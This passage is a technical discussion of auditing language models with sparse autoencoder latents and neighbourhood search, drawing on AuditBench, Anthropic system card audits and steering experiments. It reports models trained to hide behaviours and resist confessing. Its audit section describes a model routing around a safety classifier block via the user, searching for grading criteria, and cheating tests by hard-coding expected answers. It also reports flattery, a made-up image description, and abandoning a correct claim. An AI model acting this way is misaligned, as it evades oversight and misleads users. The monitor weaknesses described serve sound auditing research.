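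Averaging can hide latents within an answer too, because the researcher averaged the activations before encoding them. Suppose a latent's encoder gives 5 on the one token where the answer dodges the question and −1 on the other 49. The latent is active on that token, but the average is (5 − 49) / 50 = −0.88, which ReLU turns into zero. One sign that this happened often is that only 54 latents had p-values below 0.001, when chance would produce about 66 if all 65,536 latents had been active enough to test. Encoding each token before averaging would avoid this.

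The published code also runs the model on each answer without its question. The model was therefore processing an evasive answer rather than producing one, so the latents may reflect how evasion is worded more than what happens inside a model that is hiding something.

A neighbourhood search around latent 33404 might show what it represents and find latents that the averaging had hidden. Latent 6725 would be a poor seed, since its neighbours are likely to be about other stock phrases.

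An auditor could also test whether the 43 latents are close to the ones that keyword search finds. The auditor could pick 100 latents with deception labels from the same dictionary and read the 20 nearest neighbours of each. These neighbours would make up at most 2,000 latents, or 3% of the dictionary, so about 1.3 of the 43 would be among them by chance. If the auditor found 15, neighbourhood search would be a good way to make up for poor labels. But any search that starts from the word "deception" would miss most of the concealment latents if only one or two were found.

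### Agents with internal tools and agents without

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers instilled each behaviour by training on either made-up documents about it or example conversations. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The tougher one, KTO, penalised confessions directly.

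An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. It could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it also had one other tool. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Additional tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outside | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | Outside | 58.0% |
| Batches of user messages written by the model | Outside | 53.2% |
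| Batches of answers with the opening words supplied | Outside | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Internal | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. The five internal tools together raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the tougher training, agents with internal tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than agents that could only chat.

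The results for the outside tools depended heavily on how the techniques were presented to the agent, so a technique can look useless because the agent uses it badly. For the three best tools, a second model wrote 20 or 100 prompts at a time, ran them and returned all the responses. When the agent had to use the same techniques by itself, it succeeded only 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, no better than with chat alone.

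The sparse autoencoder tool was also a very restricted form of activation search. It ran 50 fixed prompts and took the 50 most active latents at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed syntax-related latents, and tokens whose latents had no common theme. The agent couldn't choose its own prompts, search the labels or look up a latent's neighbours. The poor score is good evidence against this tool, but weaker evidence against activation search by someone who can choose the texts.

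The sparse autoencoder did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Agents with chat alone identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, while agents with the autoencoder saw latents about AI governance and succeeded in 8. Two of the outside tools each led to 15 successes, so an auditor who had them would have gained little from the latents or their neighbours.

Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test answers. The tool returned latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were a clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The neighbours of those latents might have included one for test cases. A longer list wouldn't necessarily have helped, though, because the agents had already failed to guess the cheating from a relevant latent.

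Extra material distracted some agents, as it had in the replay of the auditing game. In one configuration, agents could read summaries of conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing tool. Those that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and the configuration's overall success rate was 30.9%.

A third model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped, perhaps because the fixed prompts didn't suggest that the user was such a researcher. When the agents had the model write user messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agents found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. Neighbourhood search doesn't depend on the prompts, but it would still struggle here because there is no reason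 to expect a latent for Anthropic to be near a latent for praise, even if one activates the other.

### How Anthropic chose latents for its own audits

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing and safety, describes an automated form of activation search. A pipeline builds datasets of contrasting pairs of texts for a list of concepts, including deception, distress and awareness of being tested, and uses them to identify latents for each concept. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added concepts such as unsafe behaviour and cheating to gain reward, along with latents that researchers had noticed while reading transcripts. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the same pipeline. None of these accounts mentions using decoder neighbours to choose latents.

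Anthropic then monitored the chosen latents during training and flagged a transcript if a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A Claude-based pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction. Researchers read the most worrying groups.

Activation search caught behaviour that a text search could have missed. A latent for strategic manipulation was active while Mythos Preview searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work. In another case, a safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission setting in a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then planned to leave the setting out and tell the user to add it when launching the script. Several latents for secrecy and evasion were active as it wrote this plan, although the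 text mentioned neither.

Secrecy latents were active both in this case and in the lying game, where the latents labelled as deception were mostly inactive. Two cases from different models are weak evidence, but an auditor with time for only one seed might do better with secrecy than with deception.

It is less clear whether the model thought it was doing anything wrong. Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Its descriptions suggested that Mythos Preview considered the workaround legitimate. Such verbalisers don't need a dictionary of latents, but their descriptions can include false details.

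Activation search can also mislead auditors about causes. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem, but the model reported that it had returned 491, the correct answer. Anthropic found active deception latents and investigated whether the model was lying on purpose. Tracing the computation showed that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and had copied that answer. The deception latents became active only after it had written the number. Their neighbours might well have been active then too, which would have made deliberate lying look like a better-supported explanation.

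For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also started from transcripts already flagged as concerning. It gave a Claude-based investigator several tools, including a search over all the latents active on a transcript. In one transcript, a user asked Opus 4.8 to describe an image that wasn't there, and the model made up a description. Its written reasoning never mentioned that the image was missing, but a "missing attachment" latent was active. In another, a "not legitimate" latent was active when the model dropped a correct claim because the user disagreed.

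Neighbourhood search is likely to miss latents like the missing-attachment one. Its label may be accurate, and it matters only because the model went on to describe an attachment that didn't exist. A search for deception would miss it, and there is no obvious reason for it to be near a deception seed. Neighbourhood search is more likely to find the "not legitimate" latent, which could plausibly be close to latents for fraud or fakery.

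In its work on Mythos Preview, Anthropic used cosine similarity between directions to interpret a latent it had already found, which represented unsafe and risky code. Steering strongly towards this latent made the model less likely to search for login credentials, because the model began to refuse the task. Steering away from it also reduced the behaviour, because the model no longer considered searching for them. To explain this, the researchers compared the latent with directions for emotions. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense. The closest were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine similarity of 0.13.

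That figure is low but probably above chance. The best match among 300 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would be about 0.05, although Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many dimensions the model has. Directions for hatred, disgust and rage probably resemble one another, so the ten matches are not independent evidence. Still, the comparison supports the researchers' view that the latent represents disapproval as well as danger. If deception latents work the same way, raising one could make a model more cautious about lying, which would make the steering results from the snail game harder to interpret.

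Adding neighbours to a monitor like Anthropic's would also create more work. Each new latent flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. Twenty neighbours that became active independently of one another would together flag

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

of them. Twenty near-duplicates of a latent already on the list would flag hardly any extra transcripts, but they would also catch hardly anything new.

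## A 2026 steering experiment that adds neighbours to an activation ranking

Liu and colleagues combined activation search with decoder neighbours for steering, which none of those audits had done. Their method, Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection (NIFS), ranks latents by how differently they activate on good and bad examples. It then fills part of the selection with close neighbours of the top-ranked latents. The experiment also compares neighbours with random latents, a control that the audits lacked.

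### What a ranking by activity leaves out

Steering with many latents usually starts from two sets of examples, such as polite and toxic sentences. Researchers score each latent by how well its activity separates the two sets and keep the k highest-scoring latents. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes such comparisons as one of two standard ways to find latents for steering, along with automatic labels. Liu and colleagues tested four scoring methods.

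| Method | Basis of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Diffmean | Difference in average activation |
| SAIF | Difference in how often the latent is active |
| STA | Both differences, keeping latents that do well on each |
| SpARE | How much the latent's activation reveals about the model's behaviour (mutual information) |

The chosen latents then form a single steering vector:

v = Σ z̄ᵢ dᵢ (latents more active on good examples) − Σ z̄ᵢ dᵢ (latents more active on bad examples)

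Here dᵢ is the latent's decoder vector and z̄ᵢ is its average activation on the examples where it is more active. If the goal is polite text, an anger latent would normally be in the second sum.

As the number of latents, k, rose from 100 to 1,500, success mostly climbed quickly and then levelled off or fell. In another test, the researchers kept the top 50 latents and added 50 drawn at random from the next 100 in the ranking, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of these selections did better than the actual top 100. A few would do so by chance, but the result suggests that the ranking below the first 50 is a poor guide to which latents to add.

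Liu and colleagues also trained linear probes, which find directions in the model's activations that separate the good examples from the bad. Top-ranked latents tended to point along these directions and lower-ranked ones mostly didn't, but there were exceptions far down the list. They attribute the exceptions to feature splitting. If a concept has split into several latents, one may be very active on the chosen examples while another, equally useful for steering, is barely active.

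A separate experiment supports the claim that rankings undervalue some latents. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, steered Gemma 2 9B with one latent at a time. Most latents had little effect, but a few worked better than the whole selected set, and in one layer the best latent ranked fairly low.

To fix this, they used fewer latents. They steered each candidate, recorded which others became more active, and kept the latents that many candidates activated. Eight latents chosen this way outperformed much larger selections on Gemma 2 9B. Nobody has compared this method directly with NIFS, so it is unclear whether low-ranked latents are easier to find by their decoder vectors or by their causal links.

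### How the neighbours get in

NIFS first expands the list from k latents to a pool of 2k. It then works down the pool from the top, adding latents to a core and selecting each one's β nearest neighbours from the pool by decoder cosine. It stops when the core and the neighbours together number k.

Suppose k is 100 and β is 3. If no two core latents share a neighbour, the final selection has 25 core latents and 75 neighbours. The pool contains 175 latents besides the core, and 100 of them rank below the original cut-off. If the neighbours were spread evenly across those 175, about 43 of the 75 would come from below the cut-off. Because the selection still has only 100 latents, NIFS would have to drop an equal number of higher-ranked ones.

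Neighbours also count for less than core latents:

new z̄ᵢ = z̄ᵢ × (highest cosine between dᵢ and any core latent's decoder vector)

A neighbour with a cosine of 0.2 therefore keeps a fifth of its strength, while one at 0.5 keeps half.

Liu and colleagues generally chose k for each ranking method from its earlier results, and chose β for each task on validation data. The plain rankings have no β, so NIFS had one more setting to tune.

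### Gains on three tasks

The researchers used Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. They steered the two smaller models at layer 14, using dictionaries of about 65,000 and 131,000 latents.

In the knowledge-conflict task, a document contradicts what the model learned in training, and the model succeeds if it answers from the document. In the sentiment task, the model continues a film review, and GPT-4o-mini rates how positive the continuation is. The detoxification task uses prompts that often lead to toxic text, and success is the share of continuations that an automatic classifier rates as non-toxic.

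The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, from adding neighbours to each ranking.

| Model | Ranking | Knowledge conflicts | Sentiment | Detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Diffmean | +0.08 | +3.02 | +4.50 |
| | SAIF | +1.79 | +1.30 | +1.53 |
| | STA | +1.19 | +2.15 | +2.21 |
| | SpARE | +1.63 | +1.31 | +1.28 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Diffmean | +1.19 | +0.61 | +0.02 |
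| | SAIF | +0.67 | +0.79 | +0.46 |
| | STA | +1.13 | +0.57 | +0.70 |
| | SpARE | +0.30 | +1.99 | +4.21 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Diffmean | +0.95 | +2.75 | +0.25 |
| | SAIF | +0.25 | +1.25 | +0.25 |
| | STA | +1.10 | +2.13 | +0.92 |
| | SpARE | +1.55 | −0.17 | +0.16 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. All 24 results for the two smaller models improved, with a median gain of 1.2 points. Over five random seeds, 17 of the 24 gains were significant at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1), compared with the two or three expected by chance alone. Gemma 3 12B improved in 11 of 12 cases, but its detoxification gains were all below one point.

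The largest gain was for Diffmean on Llama 2 7B, where detoxification success rose from 80.80% to 85.30%, so the share of toxic continuations fell by nearly a quarter, from 19.2% to 14.7%. The paper's discussion attributes this gain to SpARE, but its main results list it under Diffmean.

This result needs the most care because, at larger values of k, Diffmean made Llama 2 7B produce meaningless text, which a toxicity classifier tends to score as a success. The researchers therefore kept k at 100 here. Fluency barely changed when they added neighbours, from 3.83 to 3.84, so meaningless text probably doesn't explain the gain.

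Part of the improvement came from weighting the neighbours. The caption of the table testing this step names Gemma 2 2B, but the baselines match those for Llama 2 7B with the detoxification and knowledge-conflict columns swapped. On that reading, adding unweighted neighbours raised Diffmean's detoxification score by 2.98 points, and weighting them added another 1.52. Weighting helped in 10 of 12 comparisons.

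### Neighbours against random latents

The researchers tested whether closeness mattered by replacing the neighbours with latents drawn at random from the same pool. They ran this control on detoxification with Gemma 2 2B.

| Selection | Diffmean | SAIF | STA | SpARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ranking | 68.57 | 66.46 | 69.10 | 70.42 |
| Core only | 65.64 | 64.55 | 64.13 | 68.56 |
| Core and random latents | 66.97 | 65.63 | 64.05 | 69.06 |
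| Ten times as many latents | 66.21 | 64.84 | 65.79 | 69.06 |
| Core and neighbours (NIFS) | 70.22 | 67.65 | 70.14 | 71.64 |

Neighbours beat random latents by 2.0 to 6.1 points. This is the best evidence in the paper for neighbourhood search, because both selections share a core and draw from the same pool. Random latents improved on the core by 1.3 points at most, so filling the empty places helps little by itself.

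The advantage over the plain ranking was only 1.0 to 1.7 points. This figure matters more to an auditor, whose realistic alternative to reading neighbours is reading further down the ranking. The scores are lower than in the main results, where Diffmean reached 73.77% on the same task and neighbours added only 0.02 points. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The effect has the same direction for all four rankings, but its size is uncertain.

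The random control also doesn't show how the neighbours help. They may just strengthen the push along the core latent, since pushes in similar directions add up. Suppose three neighbours each have a cosine of 0.3 with a core latent and started with the same strength. After weighting, each adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the original push, so together they strengthen it by 27%. Random latents would add almost nothing in that direction. The extra strength could matter, because *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that latents in crowded regions need less steering strength. If turning up the core latents by 27% worked just as well, the neighbours would be helping only by strengthening that push.

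Liu and colleagues also varied β from 3 to 12 in this setting. The neighbours' average cosine stayed above the strict chance bound of 0.24, but very large neighbourhoods diluted the effect. They attribute the dilution to the weaker relevance of the extra neighbours. The fixed budget could also explain it, because with k at 100 and β at 12, the selection may have room for only eight core latents. NIFS could therefore be losing strong latents as well as adding weak ones.

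### Ten neighbours and their cosines

The paper lists two neighbours for each of Diffmean's top five latents on this task. The labels below are shortened.

| Core latent | Neighbour | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity in arts and design | Emoticons and expressions of emotion | 0.222 |
| Creativity in arts and design | Surprise or disbelief | 0.179 |
| Differing perspectives in relationships | Women's health at work | 0.536 |
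| Differing perspectives in relationships | Coding errors | 0.441 |
| Medical test results | Punctuation for pauses or changes in tone | 0.442 |
| Medical test results | Notable people and their roles | 0.215 |
| Strong frustration or anger | Profanity and strong negative emotions | 0.201 |
| Strong frustration or anger | Strong negative reactions | 0.192 |
| Vulgar sexual expressions | Frustration or dissatisfaction | 0.278 |
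| Vulgar sexual expressions | Profanity and strong negative emotions | 0.237 |

The anger and vulgarity latents have sensible neighbours, with an average cosine similarity of 0.23. The neighbours of the relationships and medical latents make little sense, yet their average cosine similarity is 0.41. After weighting, the odd neighbours therefore keep nearly twice as much of their original strength as the sensible ones.

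A fixed threshold would work badly here. A cut-off of 0.24 would keep four neighbours, including three about women's health, coding errors and punctuation, and would discard both neighbours of the anger latent. Lowering the cut-off to 0.19 would keep those two, but also all four of the odd ones. The ten cosines average 0.29, which is above the chance bound even though most of the individual neighbours fall below it.

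A cosine of 0.20 is still much higher than chance would produce in this search. The bound of 0.24 covers every pair in the dictionary, whereas NIFS compares one core latent with a small pool. If the pool held 200 evenly spread random directions, the best match would be about

√(2 ln 200 / 2,304) = 0.07

and even a pool of 3,000 would raise it only to 0.08. The anger latent's neighbours are unlikely to be accidents of geometry, although real decoder vectors are less evenly spread than this.

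These may not be the anger latent's closest neighbours, because NIFS searched only the pool. The nearest latent in the whole dictionary has a cosine of at least 0.20 and could be far closer. Comparing neighbours of the same seed is safer than applying one cut-off to every seed, because a cosine of 0.2 may be close in some regions but not in others.

### Whether the labels are wrong

The labels may make the strange neighbours look stranger than they are. Liu and colleagues took them from Neuronpedia, where GPT-4o-mini wrote many of the labels for Gemma 2 2B. One of these, about marriage and shared values, is marked "No Scores", so its page gives no indication of how well the label fits.

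Diffmean ranks the latent for medical test results third in the dictionary, which is a reason to doubt its label. Each detoxification example pairs a toxic sentence with a cleaned-up one that otherwise says much the same thing, so a latent for medical test results should be about equally active on both. This latent may instead respond to tone or sentence structure, in which case a punctuation latent would be a reasonable neighbour. But Diffmean also favours latents with large activations, so a small proportional difference might be enough for a high rank.

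Some latents with similar labels in nearby layers promote tokens that don't seem to match those labels. One, which Neuronpedia labels as discussions of women's employment and health at work, raises the scores of arrows, "&" and "ppl", which suggest shorthand more than medicine. Another, with a label about women's reproductive health and working conditions, promotes "it", "in" and "the". This is only a hint, because neither is the latent in Liu and colleagues' table, and a latent's effect on the next token can differ from what activates it. But such a mismatch would give an auditor good reason to reread the examples.

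A broader check suggests that bad labels are common. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 random latents from a Gemma 3 27B dictionary on Neuronpedia. For 155, the most activating texts had no coherent pattern. The label was accurate for only 23 of the other 45. Even if every latent had a coherent pattern and labels were accurate at that rate, both labels in a pair would be right only about 26% of the time. This dictionary is four times as wide as the one for Gemma 2 2B and belongs to a different model, so the figure may not apply to the Gemma 2 2B dictionary.

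*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on Gemma 2 2B itself by writing new text to fit each label and checking whether it activated the latent. Neuronpedia-style labels scored 0.36 out of 1 at layer 11 and 0.28 at layer 23. Liu and colleagues used a layer between these two. The test covered only ten latents per layer. GPT-5 wrote these labels, so there is little reason to expect older ones from GPT-4o-mini to be better.

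Errors of this kind should mostly hide real relationships, because wrong labels would seldom match by accident. The matching labels around anger and profanity are therefore probably about right. The mismatched labels are harder to interpret, because two latents with close decoder vectors can also have different meanings that their labels describe accurately. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in dictionaries for the small model Pythia-70M, a latent's activity typically had almost no correlation with its nearest neighbour's (a median of 0.03 or less). Faulty labels could explain some of the odd pairs, but nobody has shown that they explain the women's health or coding neighbours.

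### Latents that the examples never activate

Every neighbour in this experiment was already in the top 2k of an activation ranking. With k at 100, an auditor could find all of them by reading 200 latents, about as many as Team 1's auditor read in the 2025 auditing game. NIFS can select latents from the lower half of that list but none from outside it, so its added yield is zero by the definition used earlier.

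Rescue could still save an auditor time, because some useful latents rank low by activity, like the Lakers latent in the Kobe Bryant test. An auditor who read the top 20 latents and then their neighbours within the pool might reach such a latent sooner than by reading straight down the list. Liu and colleagues don't give the ranks of the ten neighbours in their table, so it isn't clear whether the profanity latent needed rescuing.

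A larger pool brought no further gains and sometimes made steering worse. There may still be useful latents further out, but the method couldn't have detected any that were inactive on all the examples. NIFS sets a latent's strength by multiplying its average activation on the examples by a cosine. An inactive latent therefore gets a strength of zero, and adding it leaves the steering vector unchanged, however useful its decoder vector might be.

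Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, avoided this problem. They started with 50 pairs of examples for each of five behaviours, including sycophancy and survival instinct, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge which active latents were relevant. They then searched the rest of a 65,000-latent dictionary for Llama 3 8B, giving each latent c the score

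s(c) = (average label similarity to relevant latents) − (average label similarity to irrelevant latents)

After a further check for relevance, the researchers added the best latents to the steering vector at equal strength. On average, the examples had activated 7.6 relevant latents, and this search found 10.4 more that hadn't been active. Adding them raised the average success rate from 45.6% to 52.8%, or 18 more successes across 250 test questions (50 per behaviour). They tuned the settings separately for each behaviour, which may have inflated the result. More latents didn't always help here either, as success on survival instinct peaked at around 15 to 20 latents and then declined.

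This is much better evidence that useful latents exist beyond an activation list, but the search compared labels, so it supports searching labels by meaning. Replacing label similarity with decoder cosine in the same score, with everything else fixed, would show whether neighbourhood search can also find these latents, and how many of the 10.4 both searches find.

Even then, better steering wouldn't prove that the new latents are relevant to an audit. *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, distinguishes latents that mainly capture patterns in the input from those with an understandable effect on the output. A latent of the second kind might make a model more honest when researchers steer with it, yet stay inactive whenever the model lies, so it couldn't be used to detect lying. Selecting latents by steering success would also discard good detectors that don't steer the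 model.

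## Close decoder vectors with different meanings

Some neighbouring latents in the steering experiment seem unrelated, such as one about coding and one about relationships. Their labels may be wrong, or latents with close decoder vectors can differ in meaning, and there is evidence for both explanations. Some neighbours are useless for other reasons, such as never being active. An auditor can check for each of these problems, usually with little effort.

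### Neighbours' texts as counterexamples

Researchers often test a label by giving a language model the label and a set of texts, and asking which texts activate the latent. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran this test in July 2024 with 50 texts that activated each latent and 20 random texts that didn't. It scored the answers by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of activating texts accepted + share of other texts rejected) / 2

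Guessing scores 50%. Labels scored over 80% when the counterexamples were random texts.

EleutherAI then made the test harder by using as counterexamples the ten texts that most strongly activated each of a latent's ten nearest neighbours by decoder cosine. Balanced accuracy fell to about chance, but rose again when the counterexamples came from more distant latents.

Random texts are weak counterexamples because they are usually about something else. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) point out that most latents are active on less than 0.1% of text. Suppose a latent responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but it will pass a test with random texts, few of which contain "stop". In Paulo and colleagues' ordinary tests, the median label scored 0.74, against 0.51 for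 labels assigned at random. They suggested using decoder neighbours for harder counterexamples but gave no scores for them.

EleutherAI's result partly supports neighbourhood search. The model accepted texts from a latent's neighbours about as often as the latent's own texts, and rejected random texts more easily, so close latents generally respond to similar material. However, labels are too vague to show how close latents differ. A label such as "concealing information" might fit a latent for fraud, one for surprise parties and one for medical confidentiality.

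Some of the drop isn't the labels' fault. Similar latents are often active on the same texts, and EleutherAI didn't remove the counterexamples that activated the original latent too. To see how much this could matter, suppose the model accepts 80% of texts that activate the latent and 20% of texts that don't. If a share q of the neighbours' texts also activate the latent, then

balanced accuracy = 0.8 − 0.3q

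The score is 65% if half the texts overlap and falls to 50% only if all of them do. Complete overlap is unlikely, since Lim and colleagues found in Pythia-70M that a latent's activity has almost no correlation with its nearest neighbour's. So vague labels probably explain much of the drop.

Other evidence points to vague labels. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) replaced part of a model with predictions based on labels, and the result was no better than setting that part's output to zero, mainly because the labels predicted activity on too many texts. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, looked at 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents. These latents come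 from many layers and mostly concern grammar, so labels in a single dictionary may overlap less.

McCann proposes a fairer test, but doesn't run it. Each trial uses two texts, one that activates the latent but not a similar latent, and one that activates only the similar latent. A language model is given the first latent's label and picks the text that fits it better. A label that is equally true of both latents scores about 50%. The test excludes texts that activate both. An auditor could also use these pairs to write better labels for a seed and its neighbours, since they show how the latents differ.

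### Near-identical vectors and dead neighbours

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a reason to be suspicious of a neighbour with a cosine close to 1. They studied whether dictionaries use many latents for a single concept that varies continuously, such as a position on a circle. In a toy experiment, a sparse autoencoder covered a circle with up to 24 latents, each active on a short arc. If the latents are evenly spaced, adjacent ones have a cosine of 0.71 when there are 8 and 0.97 when there are 24.

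Real dictionaries showed little sign of this. In Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, nearest neighbours were much closer than random directions, but few were extremely close. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a nearest neighbour above 0.97. In one dictionary of about 262,000 latents, Michaud and colleagues found that the nearest neighbour of every such latent was dead on a sample of more than 250 million tokens.

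Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues speculate that training had begun to cover some continuous concept with latents, and that one latent in each pair went dead when the two came too close. They ran this check on only one language-model dictionary, so near-identical neighbours may be live in others. An auditor who finds a neighbour above 0.97 should still check first whether it is active.

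The length of the passages also affects how many latents look dead. When Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens of web text through a Gemma 2 9B dictionary of 131,000 latents in passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the latents never activated. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, 5% never activated. With short passages from a collection closer to the training data, 1% never activated. The passages should therefore be as long as those used in training.

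Live neighbours with high cosines to a known latent may add little information. Bussmann and Leask tested this by adding latents from their 1,536-latent dictionary to their 768-latent one, one at a time. Of the 879 latents with a cosine above 0.7 to a latent in the smaller dictionary, 598 made reconstructions worse, mostly because the smaller dictionary already represented the same information. Of the other 657 latents, 628 improved reconstructions.

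Neighbours at the lower end of the scale can have too little in common with the starting latent. The closest matches to the "make sure" latent described earlier, one of those 657, had cosines of about 0.3. They were latents for "suggest" or "note", "surely" or "no doubt", and "protect" or "security", which are only loosely related to making sure. An auditor looking for new aspects of deception may do best with neighbours between these extremes, though the useful range will vary between dictionaries.

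### Latents that match many unrelated concepts

Some latents may be close to a seed only because they are close to many directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026) describes a search in a dictionary for GPT-2 Small for the latent closest to each of 83 concepts, including astronomy, law and beekeeping. Each concept had eight prompts that involved it and eight that didn't. The concept's direction was the difference between the average activations on the two sets, and the search returned the decoder vector closest to that direction.

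Latent 14149 was the best match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Two other latents were each the best match for five concepts, and another was the best match for four. Together, these four latents accounted for 22 of the 83 concepts. If each concept's best match had been chosen at random from 20,000 latents, there would be only about a 16% chance of any two concepts sharing one.

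The prompts may partly explain this. Like the directions built from a few examples for Claude 3 Sonnet, these directions pick up irrelevant differences between the two sets of prompts, and some of those differences may recur across concepts. When the paper added prompts about different countries that all followed one template, more concepts shared a best match. The paper also compared latents with these constructed directions and not with one another, so it doesn't show that the same few latents fill up ordinary neighbour lists. The whale latent's eighth neighbour, which was about the model starting to give information, could be an example, but one list isn't enough evidence.

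An auditor can discount frequent matches by measuring how close each candidate is to latents in general:

adjusted score = cos(seed, candidate) − average cos(random latents, candidate)

Suppose candidate A has a cosine of 0.35 with a deception seed and an average cosine of 0.30 with 1,000 random latents, while candidate B has 0.28 with the seed and an average of 0.02. A ranks higher by seed cosine alone, but subtracting the averages gives B an adjusted score of 0.26 and A only 0.05. The calculation takes seconds and needs no labels or texts.

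Even a latent that matches only one concept may play no part in how the model handles that concept. Only seven of the 83 best matches had an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those seven was never active on the prompts about its concept. Such a small sample is compatible with a true rate of inactivity anywhere from under 1% to 58%.

The paper gives a clearer example from a small synthetic model, where the correct directions are known. One well-trained dictionary had a close match for all 22 concepts that the model represented well. For two of these concepts, the match had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9997, but the matching latent was never active when the concept was present. Each of the two pointed almost exactly opposite to another concept, and the same latent matched both. Because a latent's activation can't be negative, it was active only for the other concept.

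This mistake shouldn't affect a normal neighbourhood search, which would put a vector pointing the opposite way at the bottom of the list, but it would affect an auditor who sorted by absolute cosine. Poor training causes a different failure, in which a latent points the right way but often stays inactive because other latents have higher activations and the dictionary allows only a few to be active per token. In the paper's first experiment with a badly trained dictionary, 17 of 22 matches were inactive, mostly for this reason.

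Among active latents, cosine also predicted the effect of switching a latent off less well in the bad dictionary. Its correlation with the measured effect (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.47, compared with 0.86 in the good dictionary. Running new test texts through the model, as described earlier, would expose inactive matches like these. This takes a single pass and much less compute than steering.

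### Composite latents

A latent can combine two concepts. Suppose the training text contains many accounts of fraud trials, so that deception and legal settings often occur together. A dictionary could represent such a passage with a separate latent for each concept or with one latent for deception in a legal setting. If the concepts have perpendicular directions and each has a strength of 1, the separate latents add 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty. A composite latent pointing halfway between them needs a strength of √2, so it adds only about 1.41. Training can therefore favour the composite, although it takes up one more place in the dictionary.

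*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* offers some evidence that latents are composites. A second sparse autoencoder, trained on the decoder vectors of the first, broke an "Einstein" latent into parts for scientist, Germany and famous person. High cosines between split latents don't prove that those latents are composites. Latents for several kinds of deception could be close because they share a deception component, or because the model itself has several similar but distinct concepts.

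The composite for deception in a legal setting has a cosine of 0.71 with both deception and legal settings. "Deception in exams" and "divorce in a legal setting" would both have a cosine of 0.5 with this composite. If an auditor used it as the seed, the two would rank equally, even though only the first involves deception. The auditor could read through many courtroom latents without learning anything about deception.

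Searching from the average of several composites helps, provided that deception is the only thing they have in common. If the seeds are "deception in a legal setting" and "deception in exams", a latent for deception in politics has a cosine of 0.58 with their average, while the divorce latent has 0.29. The politics latent's cosine with either seed alone is 0.5, no higher than the divorce latent's cosine with the legal seed.

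### Feature absorption

Composite latents can also leave gaps in a general latent's activity. Suppose a dictionary has a general deception latent and a narrower one for tax fraud. Since tax fraud always involves deception, training can reduce the sparsity penalty by adding the deception direction to the tax-fraud latent's decoder vector and leaving the general latent inactive on those texts. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* summarises work by David Chanin and colleagues, who found this effect, called feature absorption, in dictionaries for real language models. Changing a dictionary's size or sparsity didn't solve the problem.

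Absorption is dangerous for a monitor that relies on one latent, because a general deception latent may look reliable when tested on a few ordinary lies but miss every case of tax fraud. Absorption is also one of the best reasons to read a seed's neighbours, because the tax-fraud latent's decoder vector contains part of the seed's direction. If that part and the part specific to tax fraud are perpendicular and equally strong, the vector's cosine with the seed is 0.71, and the latent should be near the top of the list of neighbours.

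This makes comparing activations less simple than it sounds. An absorbing latent and the general latent may never be active together, so their activation similarity can be zero even when the neighbour is just what the auditor needs. Suvorikova and colleagues work out the figures for an idealised split, in which several narrower latents have the same decoder vector as a general one and divide its activity among them. The activation similarity between the general latent and each narrow one is

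√(narrow latent's share of the general latent's squared activity)

For a weekday latent that splits evenly into seven, this is √(1/7) = 0.38. A rule that drops neighbours with little shared activity would discard good neighbours.

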